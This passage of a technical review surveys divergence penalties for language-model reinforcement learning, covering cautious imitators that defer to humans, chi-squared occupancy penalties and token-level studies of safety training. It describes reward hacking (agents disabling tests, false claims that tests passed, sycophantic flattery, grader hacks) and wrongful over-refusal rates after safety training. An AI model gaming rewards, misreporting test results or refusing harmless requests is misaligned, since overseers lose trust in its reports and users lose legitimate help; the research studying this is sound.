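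A divergence budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens and one of 20 nats over 512 tokens both average 0.039 nats per token. The teacher trained under the first budget was sometimes silent, and the teacher trained under the second was silent most consistently. Cohen and colleagues conclude that practitioners should think in terms of total divergence. Their advice matters most for long reasoning traces and agent sessions, because the policy can use up much of a large total at the start.

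Other work on long responses supports the reasoning about length. In reinforcement learning, a policy often trains on responses written by a slightly different version of itself, and the algorithm's estimates become unreliable if the two versions diverge. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the classical bounds on this error grow with the square of the response length. For the same divergence per token, the bound is therefore 10,000 times looser for 10,000 tokens than for 100. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that early changes contribute more to the error because they affect everything after them. Both papers measure divergence from the version that generated the data, not from a fixed reference model, so they don't replicate the teacher experiment.

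*FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a training method for agents, takes the opposite approach. It discards a training example if the estimated average divergence per token exceeds a threshold. It uses an average so that the scale is the same for examples of any length. An average is convenient for filtering out stale data, but it would be a poor limit on how far an agent may depart from its reference model, because an example ten times as long can accumulate ten times the total divergence before the filter rejects it.

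### Why not total variation distance?

These results might suggest that KL divergence is simply the wrong measure, but Cohen and colleagues defend it against one common alternative. Total variation distance, half the summed absolute differences in probability, depends only on how much probability moves, and not on how unlikely the outcome was before. Suppose a policy raises the probability of an action by 5 percentage points:

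| Change in probability | Total variation distance | KL(policy ‖ reference) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 0.05 | 0.01 nats |
| One in a million to 5% | 0.05 | 0.49 nats |
| 0 to 5% | 0.05 | Infinite |

Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a limit on total variation distance, a reward-maximizing policy increases the probability only of actions that maximize expected reward. Moving a given amount of probability counts the same toward the limit whichever action receives it, so moving any to the second-best action would gain less reward. The result holds even if the reference model is a perfect copy of the trusted people. If the highest-reward actions are the dangerous ones, the policy can stay within the limit while making only dangerous actions more likely.

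As the table shows, KL divergence is much stricter about actions that the reference model rarely or never takes. This strictness helps when the reference model is right about what people would never do, but it helps much less when the reference model is an imitator that assigns some probability to every simple behavior.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping KL divergence but replacing the reference model with an imitator based on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator deliberately underestimates probabilities. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person what to do.

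Suppose that, under three plausible models of an adviser, she praises a weak business plan with probability 10%, 5% and 0%, and is otherwise frank. The cautious imitator is frank 90% of the time and asks her the other 10%. It never praises the plan, because a single plausible model that rules out a behavior is enough to block it.

If the set includes the true model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a policy that stays within a KL budget relative to the imitator also stays within that budget relative to the person. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do."

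An imitator that always asked the human what to do would be safe but useless. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking has a finite expected value, so requests become rare. In a toy example, the imitator chose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run (1.5% of steps), and no client quit. The theorem guarantees much less than this. With the example's settings, and assuming equal starting weights for the models, its upper limit on the expected sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while asking at every step of a run would give a sum of only 32,768.

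The proof also requires one of the models considered to match the person exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit this is often unrealistic, and they offer no general way to choose how many models to take seriously. No one has found a practical version for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step toward one, but they hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless a strong argument shows that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

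*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) tests a related method on a real model. The algorithm draws a response from one of several models at random and tends to accept it only if enough of the others also find it likely. After R rejections, it gives no answer. The probability of an unsafe response is at most R times the average for the safest models in the group, and nobody needs to know which models those are. The test used 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. The algorithm never returned one, and by R = 4 it always gave an answer. The test was easy, because the unsafe source put all its probability on its own images. For long text, even harmless models may agree so little on exact wording that the algorithm would almost always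 abstain. Any ensemble version of the cautious imitator would probably have the same problem.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that a learned reward may not extend to new situations any better than a model of normal behavior does. The first answered that people can recognize a cure for malaria as good even if they would never take the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues largely concede the objection, and aim for performance that is somewhat superhuman and avoids catastrophe. Another suggestion on the post, offered without a test, was to apply the KL penalty at several scales, such as to individual tokens and to a summary of the whole response. A summary of the silent teacher's conversation would look strange even though most of the conversation's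 tokens looked normal.

Later theory keeps the requests for help but drops the divergence budget. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks a mentor in unfamiliar situations. Under standard assumptions, it learns to earn high reward while the share of steps on which it asks shrinks toward zero. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, study an agent that maximizes reward almost all the time. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes they could fall as low as −L, where L is a large number. Once it is used to good rewards, it treats anything new as a risk of disaster, and it hands control to a trusted mentor when its expected reward drops too far. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for a large enough L, the agent never causes a given simple event before a mentor does. The L that guarantees this doubles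 with each extra bit needed to describe the event, so 20 more bits require an L about a million times larger. The agent also avoids beneficial novelty, including results that no mentor could achieve. Like the idealized imitator in the 2024 theorem, it is not computable, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave experiments to future work.

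## The case for a different measure of distance

The cautious imitator replaces the reference model but keeps KL divergence, while other researchers do the opposite. These researchers agree that a policy should stay close to behavior people have already seen and accepted, but they think KL divergence over a policy's next actions measures closeness poorly. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose comparing the situations that policies reach as well as the actions they take, and using the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes increases in rare behavior much more heavily than KL does.

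### Where a policy ends up

In reinforcement learning, each action affects the situation the policy faces next. The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of its time that it spends in each situation s taking each action a:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(the policy is in s and takes a at step t)

The sum runs over all steps t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one.

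Suppose a coding agent works for 1,000 steps. At each step it can disable the test suite, which it cannot turn back on. The reference policy does this with probability 1 in 10,000 per step and the trained policy with probability 1 in 100. The policies are otherwise identical. On average, the tests are disabled for 4.8% of the steps under the reference policy and 90% under the trained policy. The KL divergence between the policies' actions averages only 0.0036 nats per step, but the divergence between their distributions over situations (tests on or tests off) is 2.4 nats.

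Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this gap rules out a general guarantee. For any penalty on the average divergence between actions, from a broad family that includes KL, there is an environment where some policy beats the reference policy on the penalized proxy reward but earns less gold reward. In their example, the policy doubles a tiny probability of moving from a good situation to a bad one. With longer episodes, the divergence per step can be arbitrarily small. Yet the bad situation's share of the time spent in the two situations rises from half to about two-thirds.

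Adding up the divergence over the whole episode, as Cohen and colleagues recommend, would reveal the problem. The coding agent's total is 3.6 nats. The total is never less than the KL divergence between the situations reached, but it also includes every difference in action that leads to the same situations, which an occupancy measure over situations alone leaves out. A budget on this total strict enough to keep the tests on might therefore also prevent harmless changes in how the agent writes code.

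### A guarantee based on correlation

A definition of reward hacking has to distinguish a reasonable proxy that breaks down from one that was bad from the start. Training on the negative of the gold reward would also lower the gold reward, but few people would call that hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues count a reward as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the gold reward over the situations and actions of the reference policy. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less gold reward than the reference policy.

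In their traffic simulation, self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. When the self-driving cars also drive like people, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy for commute time. But a policy trained to maximize average speed stops a car on the on-ramp. Highway traffic then flows freely, while the cars behind the stopped car wait indefinitely.

The chi-squared divergence between two occupancy measures is

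χ² = Σ (μ_policy − μ_reference)² / μ_reference

and the main theorem is

gain in gold reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy.

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The quantity "proxy − r × gold" then has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching policies can change the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the reference policy. So the proxy gain minus r times the gold gain is at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

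Suppose r is 0.8 and a policy has gained one standard deviation of proxy reward. If χ² is 1, the theorem guarantees that gold reward has risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, it guarantees only that gold reward has fallen by no more than 0.25 standard deviations. The same proxy gain is therefore less reassuring when the policy has moved further to get it.

A good reward model meets the correlation condition. If its mean squared error on the reference policy's behavior is at most 20% of the gold reward's variance, the correlation r is at least 0.8. However, the theorem may not guarantee an improvement even when one is possible. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where some policy raises both rewards, but the theorem guarantees no positive gain for any policy.

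### The same changes under both divergences

For a single behavior whose probability rises from q to p, the minimum chi-squared divergence is (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)). This gives:

| Change in probability | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| One in a thousand to 1% | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 5% to 50% | 0.83 | 4.3 |

Raising a behavior's probability from 5% to 50% produces about ten times as much KL divergence as raising it from one in a million to 1%, but less than a twentieth as much chi-squared divergence. A KL limit just large enough to allow the first change would also allow a one-in-a-million behavior to reach about 8%. Under the matching chi-squared limit, that behavior could reach only 0.2%.

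Chi-squared is the better choice for behavior that is rare in the reference model but disastrous. It is less useful against sycophancy, which the reference model may already show fairly often. A model that went from flattering 5% of users to flattering all of them would have a chi-squared divergence of only 19.

The choice of divergence also matters when rewards have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues note that the weakness they found in KL remains when it compares occupancy measures, so changing what KL compares is not enough. Switching to chi-squared divergence helps more, because bounding it limits how much the average of any quantity with finite variance under the reference model can change.

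In the earlier example, the reference model scores above t with probability 1/t², and the policy raises this to 10/t. The policy gains about 20 points of reward at any t. The table shows the policy's divergence in this example and for an even heavier tail, where the same change gains about 30 points.

| Divergence and tail | t = 100 | t = 10,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, 1/t² | 0.60 | 0.011 | 0.00015 |
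| Chi-squared, 1/t² | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chi-squared, 1/t^1.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

The 1/t² tail is right at the boundary where the variance becomes infinite. Beyond it, chi-squared has the same weakness as KL.

### Five tests

Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a second network, called a discriminator, because no one can list every situation an agent might reach. The discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's situations and actions from the reference policy's. If perfectly trained, it outputs ln(μ_policy/μ_reference). Averaging the exponential of that output over the policy's behavior and subtracting 1 gives χ². Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy, with a penalty on each reward that grows with the estimated ratio. They call this method occupancy-regularized policy optimization, or ORPO.

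To keep training stable, they cap the penalty and leave out the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ². Leaving out these values discards some of the large ratios that χ² is supposed to penalize.

They tested the idea in five environments, each with a proxy reward that a policy can hack:

- **Traffic:** the on-ramp simulation, with average speed as the proxy for short commutes.
- **Pandemic:** a policy sets lockdown levels in a simulated COVID-19 outbreak, and the proxy omits the political cost.
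- **Glucose:** a policy gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of health.
- **Chat:** a 1.4-billion-parameter language model trains against a 70-million-parameter reward model, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward.
- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters plants in a small grid world, and the proxy adds a bonus for standing at a sprinkler from which all the plants look watered.

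The table gives the median gold reward (higher is better) over five runs at the best penalty strength. The occupancy columns show the better of two versions, one based on situations alone and one that also includes actions.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
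| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

The glucose test is the strongest evidence for occupancy measures. Slightly smaller doses save money and barely change the policy's actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. With both KL and chi-squared, penalizing divergence in occupancy produced a large improvement on the reference policy, while penalizing divergence in actions produced none. Chi-squared made more difference in the tomato test, and KL over occupancy did slightly better in the pandemic test.

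In the chat test, the two KL columns are the same by definition, and KL and chi-squared differ only slightly. The clearer advantage of chi-squared was reliability. Chi-squared beat the reference policy at five of the nine penalty strengths tested, compared with two for KL. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models with the reference model, the median win rate was 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. But one of the five KL runs hacked the reward and won only 11.9% of comparisons, while the worst chi-squared run won 52.0%.

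Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength for each method using the gold reward, which a real developer wouldn't have. This choice can matter a lot. In the traffic test, using a quarter of the best strength for the chi-squared penalty over situations and actions lowered the gold reward from −1.15 to −54.35 thousand, nearly as bad as with no penalty.

### Planning for the worst gold reward

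Many different gold rewards could have the same correlation with a given proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If P is the gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, they show that

gain in gold reward ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

This is a sharper version of the earlier theorem. With r = 0.8, P = 1 and χ² = 1, it raises the guaranteed gain from 0.5 standard deviations to 0.8. With χ² = 4, it raises the guaranteed gain only from −0.25 to −0.24.

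They also found that ORPO's discriminator gets too little training in practice, so the policy can still enter situations that the reference policy never visits, where the correlation gives no information about the gold reward. In the traffic test, the ORPO policy spent about 0.04% of its time in such situations. More discriminator training halved that figure, and their own max-min method reduced it to zero.

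The next table shows the worst-case gold reward, in standard deviations relative to the reference policy, and then the actual gold reward.

| Environment | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min | Actual, reference | Actual, ORPO | Actual, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −5.3 million | −63 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 |
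| Chat | −1.84 | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |
| Tomatoes | −1.51 | −1.37 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |

The max-min policies have much better worst cases in most environments, as expected, since they were trained for that. On actual gold reward, ORPO did better in three environments and max-min in two. In the pandemic test, ORPO scored below the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

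The reference policy's worst case is zero by construction. Every worst case in the table is negative, so the theory did not guarantee an improvement for any of these policies, though nearly all of them improved. Liu and colleagues obtained positive guarantees only by assuming that the gold reward is a weighted sum of known features. Under that assumption, a variant of their method guaranteed gains of 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. When they let the gold reward include features missing from the proxy, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

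Another difficulty is that measuring the correlation r requires the gold reward. A traffic policy trained assuming r is 0.9 has a worst case of −95,100 if r is 0.3, compared with −268 for a policy trained with the right value.

### Chi-squared in preference training

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) also arrive at chi-squared divergence in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, but by a different argument. They study language models trained on a fixed set of human comparisons between responses from the reference model. They argue that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimization in this setting, because it does not adequately reflect how unreliable the learned reward becomes as the policy moves away from the reference model.

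Chi-squared does reflect this. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again, a reward model's average error on the policy's responses is at most its root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses times √(1 + χ²). If that error is 0.1 points and χ² is 99, the average error on the policy's responses is at most 1 point. (Huang and colleagues include a factor of ½ in their definition of chi-squared, so their values are half those used here.)

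Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. In place of DPO's implied reward, β × ln(policy/reference), it uses

β × [policy/reference + ln(policy/reference)]

The extra term limits how much more likely any response can become. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 times more likely. Under the combined penalty, the limit is roughly 11 times, up to a constant factor.

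Huang and colleagues prove that with n comparisons, χPO's policy falls short of any other policy by at most an amount proportional to √((1 + χ²)/n), where χ² is the other policy's χ²-divergence from the reference model. χPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well, while standard guarantees for DPO depend on the policy that the data cover worst. But the constant in the χPO result grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that a developer can't observe. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the method to private or corrupted preference labels.

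### Long responses and agents

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in ordinary chat training, the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the usual divergence between actions. This is because the situation at each token is the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two divergences to differ for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

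Whether the measures differ depends on how someone defines a situation. If a situation is the agent's entire transcript, including the tools' replies, then no two paths lead to the same situation, and the KL divergence is again the sum over actions. The measures differ only if someone groups transcripts into broader situations, such as "tests disabled". Grouping them requires knowing in advance which distinctions matter.

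Chi-squared has its own problem with long responses, because 1 + χ² multiplies across tokens while KL divergence adds. Suppose each token independently contributes 0.002 nats of KL. For a change this small, chi-squared is about twice the KL, or 0.004 per token.

| Response length | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 1 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 tokens | 10 | 470 million |

With a chi-squared divergence of 470 million, the guarantees above are useless, even if the policy has changed only its phrasing. The divergence is also impractical to estimate, because it is an average that depends on extremely rare responses with enormous probability ratios.

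A discriminator could compare broader situations instead, but training one well takes a lot of data. In the bound Liu and colleagues prove, part of the error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that part takes 16 times as many samples. In the pandemic and glucose tests, their better-trained discriminators still found no situations outside the reference policy's experience. Liu and colleagues suspect that the networks missed rare ones.

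*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures distance in the reward model's internal representations instead. It penalizes responses whose representations are far from the average for the supervised model's responses, with more weight on directions in which those responses vary little. Two answers with the same meaning but different wording could then count as close. However, the measure relies on representations from the same reward model whose errors it is meant to guard against.

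### Size without direction

A more basic objection applies to KL, chi-squared and any other measure that uses only the two models' probabilities. Suppose the reference model reviews weak business plans frankly half the time and flatters the user the other half. One policy becomes frank 90% of the time, and another flatters 90% of the time. Both have a KL divergence of 0.37 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 0.64 from the reference, even though the first has improved and the second has become sycophantic.

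The proxy reward determines which of these happens, and a KL penalty affects only how far the policy moves from the reference model. *GARDO* (2025) makes the same point about reward hacking in image generators.

The best policy under a KL penalty also leaves the odds between equally rewarded responses unchanged, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) applies this to automatic graders that reward hacks and honest solutions equally. Suppose the reference model passes the grader in 10% of its attempts, and training raises this to 100%:

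| Reference model's attempts | Trained policy | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% honest, 2% hacks | 80% honest, 20% hacks | 2.3 | 9 |
| 2% honest, 8% hacks | 20% honest, 80% hacks | 2.3 | 9 |

The two policies have the same divergence, but one mostly solves the problem and the other mostly cheats. Real training can depart from these proportions, because what a network learns on one prompt affects its behavior on others. *Wrong the Same Way* reports that this effect can suppress or amplify hacking.

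The guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues avoids the objection only by adding information about direction: the gain in proxy reward and the proxy's correlation with the gold reward. Without a trustworthy proxy, a smaller distance limits improvement as well as harm. With a better proxy, a policy can safely move further, as in Gao's experiments. Ackermann and colleagues trained language models against reward models of different quality. Periodically resetting the reference, which lets the policy move further from its starting point, sometimes worked better than keeping it fixed. With their most accurate reward model, resetting did slightly better than their own gradient penalty.

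## Whether the change is spread out or concentrated in a few tokens

Divergence doesn't show in which direction a model has changed, but its size could still be informative if the model changes by about the same amount throughout a response, because the per-token average would then describe every part reasonably well. If a few tokens decide the outcome, the average mostly describes tokens that don't matter, which favors the view that divergence misses the important changes.

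Suppose two policies each diverge from the reference model by 2 nats over a 1,000-token response, or an average of 0.002 nats per token. One spreads the change evenly, so where the reference is split 50–50 between two words, this policy is split about 53–47. The other matches the reference except at a single token, where it always chooses a word that the reference chooses 13.5% of the time. If that word begins a false claim that a software test has passed, the second policy makes the claim every time. Neither the average divergence nor the total, which Cohen and colleagues prefer, can distinguish the two policies.

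### The change at each token

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) measured how reinforcement learning on math problems changes a model token by token. It compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. SimpleRL was trained with GRPO, and DAPO with a variant that drops the KL penalty and lets a token's probability rise further in each update. The trained models answered problems from AIME, a hard high-school math competition, 32 times each. At every token of those answers, the researchers gave the base and trained models the same preceding text and compared their predictions for the next token.

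They used the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The team preferred Jensen-Shannon divergence to KL for three reasons. Swapping the two models doesn't change its value. It can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so a few extreme tokens can't dominate the statistics. It also stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability, which happened often here because the team kept only each model's most likely tokens, up to 70% of the total probability.

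The JS divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO, so the changes are sparse even without a KL penalty. The pattern also held for other Qwen models, a Mistral model and a set of difficult science questions, and when the team used the full distributions. Divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose slightly near the end, although individual responses varied a lot.

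Changes can be sparser without being smaller. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a tighter limit on each update, fewer tokens changed, but the most affected tokens changed more. In a run they tracked over time, the most-changed positions also moved away from the base model faster than the rest, so an average over all tokens would have described those positions less and less accurately.

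Other measures also show that the change is concentrated in a few tokens. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan et al., 2026) compared four pairs of models and found that reinforcement learning changed the most likely next token at only 1% to 4% of positions. The new top token had usually ranked second or third in the base model. *What Broke & Why* found that 5% of tokens accounted for half of the total change in log-probability, and 10% accounted for 70%. The base model's uncertainty closely predicted which tokens would change most, with a rank correlation of 0.95. DAPO was a partial exception because it also overrode some of the base model's confident predictions.

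The JS divergence has a weakness when the concern is rare behavior:

| Change in a token's probability | KL(policy ‖ reference), nats | JS, nats |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| 10% to 50% | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 5% to 100% | 3.0 | 0.59 |
| One in a million to 100% | 13.8 | 0.69 |

Meng and colleagues counted a position as highly divergent above 0.1 nats. A position where a harmful token's probability rose from one in a million to 1% would therefore be counted as unchanged, and keeping only the top 70% of probability would usually remove that token. Their results show that large changes are sparse, but can't rule out small, widespread increases in the probability of rare tokens.

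### Swapping tokens between models

Meng and colleagues tested whether the few large changes cause the gain in accuracy. They generated responses with the base model but drew the next token from the trained model wherever the JS divergence passed a threshold. The base model then continued from the new token. They also did the reverse, putting the base model's tokens into the trained model's responses. The table gives the average number of tokens swapped per response, leaving out swaps in which both models produced the same token.

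| Problems and trained model | Trained model's tokens put into base responses | Accuracy | Base model's tokens put into trained responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% to over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% to under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% to over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% to under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% to over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% to under 4% |
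| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5% to over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% to under 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the gain comes from many token choices rather than one. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have found them interchangeable with the originals.

Part of this result follows from the design. If the threshold is low enough, the mixed responses must resemble the trained model's, because the swaps remove every large difference. Meng and colleagues prove that the mixture's KL divergence from the trained model is at most the threshold times the number of unswapped tokens. The experiment also shows that few swaps were needed, which the design does not guarantee.

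The same caution applies more strongly to Akgül and colleagues' finding that swaps recovered the trained model's accuracy exactly. They always chose the most likely token, so replacing every disagreement reproduces the trained model's response word for word. Their control, which inserted random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens, is more informative. Its accuracy was no better than the base model's, and often worse.

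Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used a stricter control. They worked with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 120 AIME problems. Wherever the two models' likeliest tokens differed, they used the trained model's choice, and they sampled everything else from the base model. These replacements made up about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. They then varied what went into the base model's responses:

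| Change to the base model's responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| First word is always "Alright" | 13.2% |
| "Alright", then the base model's likeliest token at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| Trained model's token at each disagreement, including "Alright" at the start | 18.4% |
| Full trained model, for comparison | 19.3% |

One opening word produced about a third of the gain. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that divergence peaked at the first two tokens of a response, and that forcing the opening had a larger effect, recovering most of the gain.

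An opening word can have this much influence because every later token depends on it. With the replacements, responses in Zhang, Lu and colleagues' experiment grew from an average of 3,248 tokens to 6,217, although the base model still wrote 96% of the tokens. If the base model had started 1% of its responses with "Alright", making that word certain would add 4.6 nats of divergence. Averaged over 6,217 tokens, that is 0.0007 nats per token, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise.

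But a large divergence at a token doesn't prove that the token matters. Three-quarters of the replacements that Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined were ordinary changes of wording. Meng and colleagues tried weighting tokens during training by how much the latest updates had changed them. Giving more weight to the tokens that had changed most raised average accuracy from 42.5% to 45.1%, but giving more weight to those that had changed least raised it to 44.9%.

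All these experiments concern mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. They make it plausible that a few tokens could also determine whether a model flatters, deceives or cheats, but none tested such behavior.

### Denser changes from other training methods

Further training does not always produce sparse change. Meng and colleagues also examined a version of Qwen2.5-32B after supervised fine-tuning on 42,000 examples of another model's reasoning. It had many more highly divergent positions, spread across the whole response, and was more likely to promote tokens to which the base model had given low probability. *The Imitation Game* (2026) likewise found broader changes from supervised fine-tuning than from GRPO. Many of the changed tokens were formatting or descriptive words, which add to the divergence without necessarily affecting what the model will and won't do.

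Much of the difference may come from training on the model's own responses, which Shenfeld and colleagues credit with keeping a policy near its starting point. But some reinforcement learning methods also change predictions at many positions. *Rebellious Student* (2026) found that GRPO stayed close to the base model at most positions, while RLRT, a method meant to encourage exploration, diverged sharply at far more positions. RLRT was also more than ten times as likely as GRPO to make a token the most probable one when the base model had given it a probability below one in a thousand.

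The average divergence per token therefore describes a typical supervised model better than it describes one trained with GRPO. Two models can have the same average even if one has slightly reworded everything and the other has completely changed a few decisions. This is another reason not to rank training methods by divergence.

### Where safety training changes a response

Studies of safety training provide evidence more closely related to harmful behavior. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama and Gemma chat models with their base models on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. At each token of the answer, they computed KL(chat model ‖ base model) given the request and the harmful answer so far. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later, and they concluded that most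 of the divergence produced by safety training was in the opening tokens.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation. Once a response has begun as a refusal, a language model tends to continue it as one, so training has little to correct at later tokens. The gradient there is small, and those predictions stay close to the base model's.

The usual estimate, based on the policy's own responses, would miss this pattern. A policy that nearly always refuses almost never writes a harmful answer, so the estimate includes the new refusals but not the nearly unchanged predictions that would follow a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues had to supply the harmful text themselves to find those predictions.

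Other training designs put the change elsewhere. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer it. The divergence between an aligned and an unaligned version was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that expressed the decision and then faded. Both versions differed sharply from the base model from the first token, because the base model starts answering immediately. Much of their divergence from the base model therefore comes from the shared format of assessing first, so comparing the two versions with each other isolates the safety decision better.

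### Desired changes that need a large divergence

If a base model refuses 5% of harmful requests and safety training raises this to 99%, the divergence on those requests must be at least 2.9 nats per response. If the divergence were limited to 1 nat, the refusal rate could reach at most 56%, so a low divergence on these prompts would mean that the training had failed.

In *SAVeR²* (November 2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues found spread-out change in reasoning models. They used reinforcement learning to reward models for recognizing harmful requests in their reasoning, keeping both the reasoning and the answer harmless, and offering safe advice. They then averaged the divergence from the starting model at each token position, using only responses long enough to reach that position. The average divergence was high throughout the response on safety prompts and very low on general ones.

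The test scores fit that pattern. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. Divergence on general prompts was low partly because the training data included general reasoning problems and the method removed the part of each safety update that conflicted with learning from them.

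Safety prompts and general prompts leave out harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Across three tests of such requests, the starting model wrongly refused an average of 5% of harmless prompts. A version trained without such examples refused 48%, and adding them to the training data reduced this only to 22%. Sun and colleagues don't report the divergence on these prompts, so their two curves can't show the increase in wrongful refusals.

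The choice of reference model can even make the worse model look better. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the probabilities that three Qwen models gave to a harmful response. The safety-trained model gave it much lower probabilities than the base model did, but a version misaligned by fine-tuning on insecure code gave it probabilities close to the base model's again. Measured from the base model, the misaligned model therefore diverges less on that response than the safe one does. A developer who wants to detect the loss of safety training should measure divergence from the safety-trained model instead.

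### Limiting change only where it matters

If safety depends on a small set of tokens, a penalty could target only those. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for such tokens by comparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model on harmful requests. They selected the 50 vocabulary items whose probability had increased most on average in the instruction-tuned model, including "I", "cannot" and "assistant".

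They then changed the probabilities of these tokens in the base model. Multiplying their odds by about 150 at every step reduced harmful compliance from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same to 50 random tokens gave 35.0%. Blocking the selected tokens raised harmful compliance to 41.5%. Multiplying the odds by about 150 is a very large change, and the experiment didn't check whether the model could still answer harmless questions. Because they intervened on the base model, the result shows that these tokens can trigger refusals but doesn't establish that the safety-trained model depends on them.

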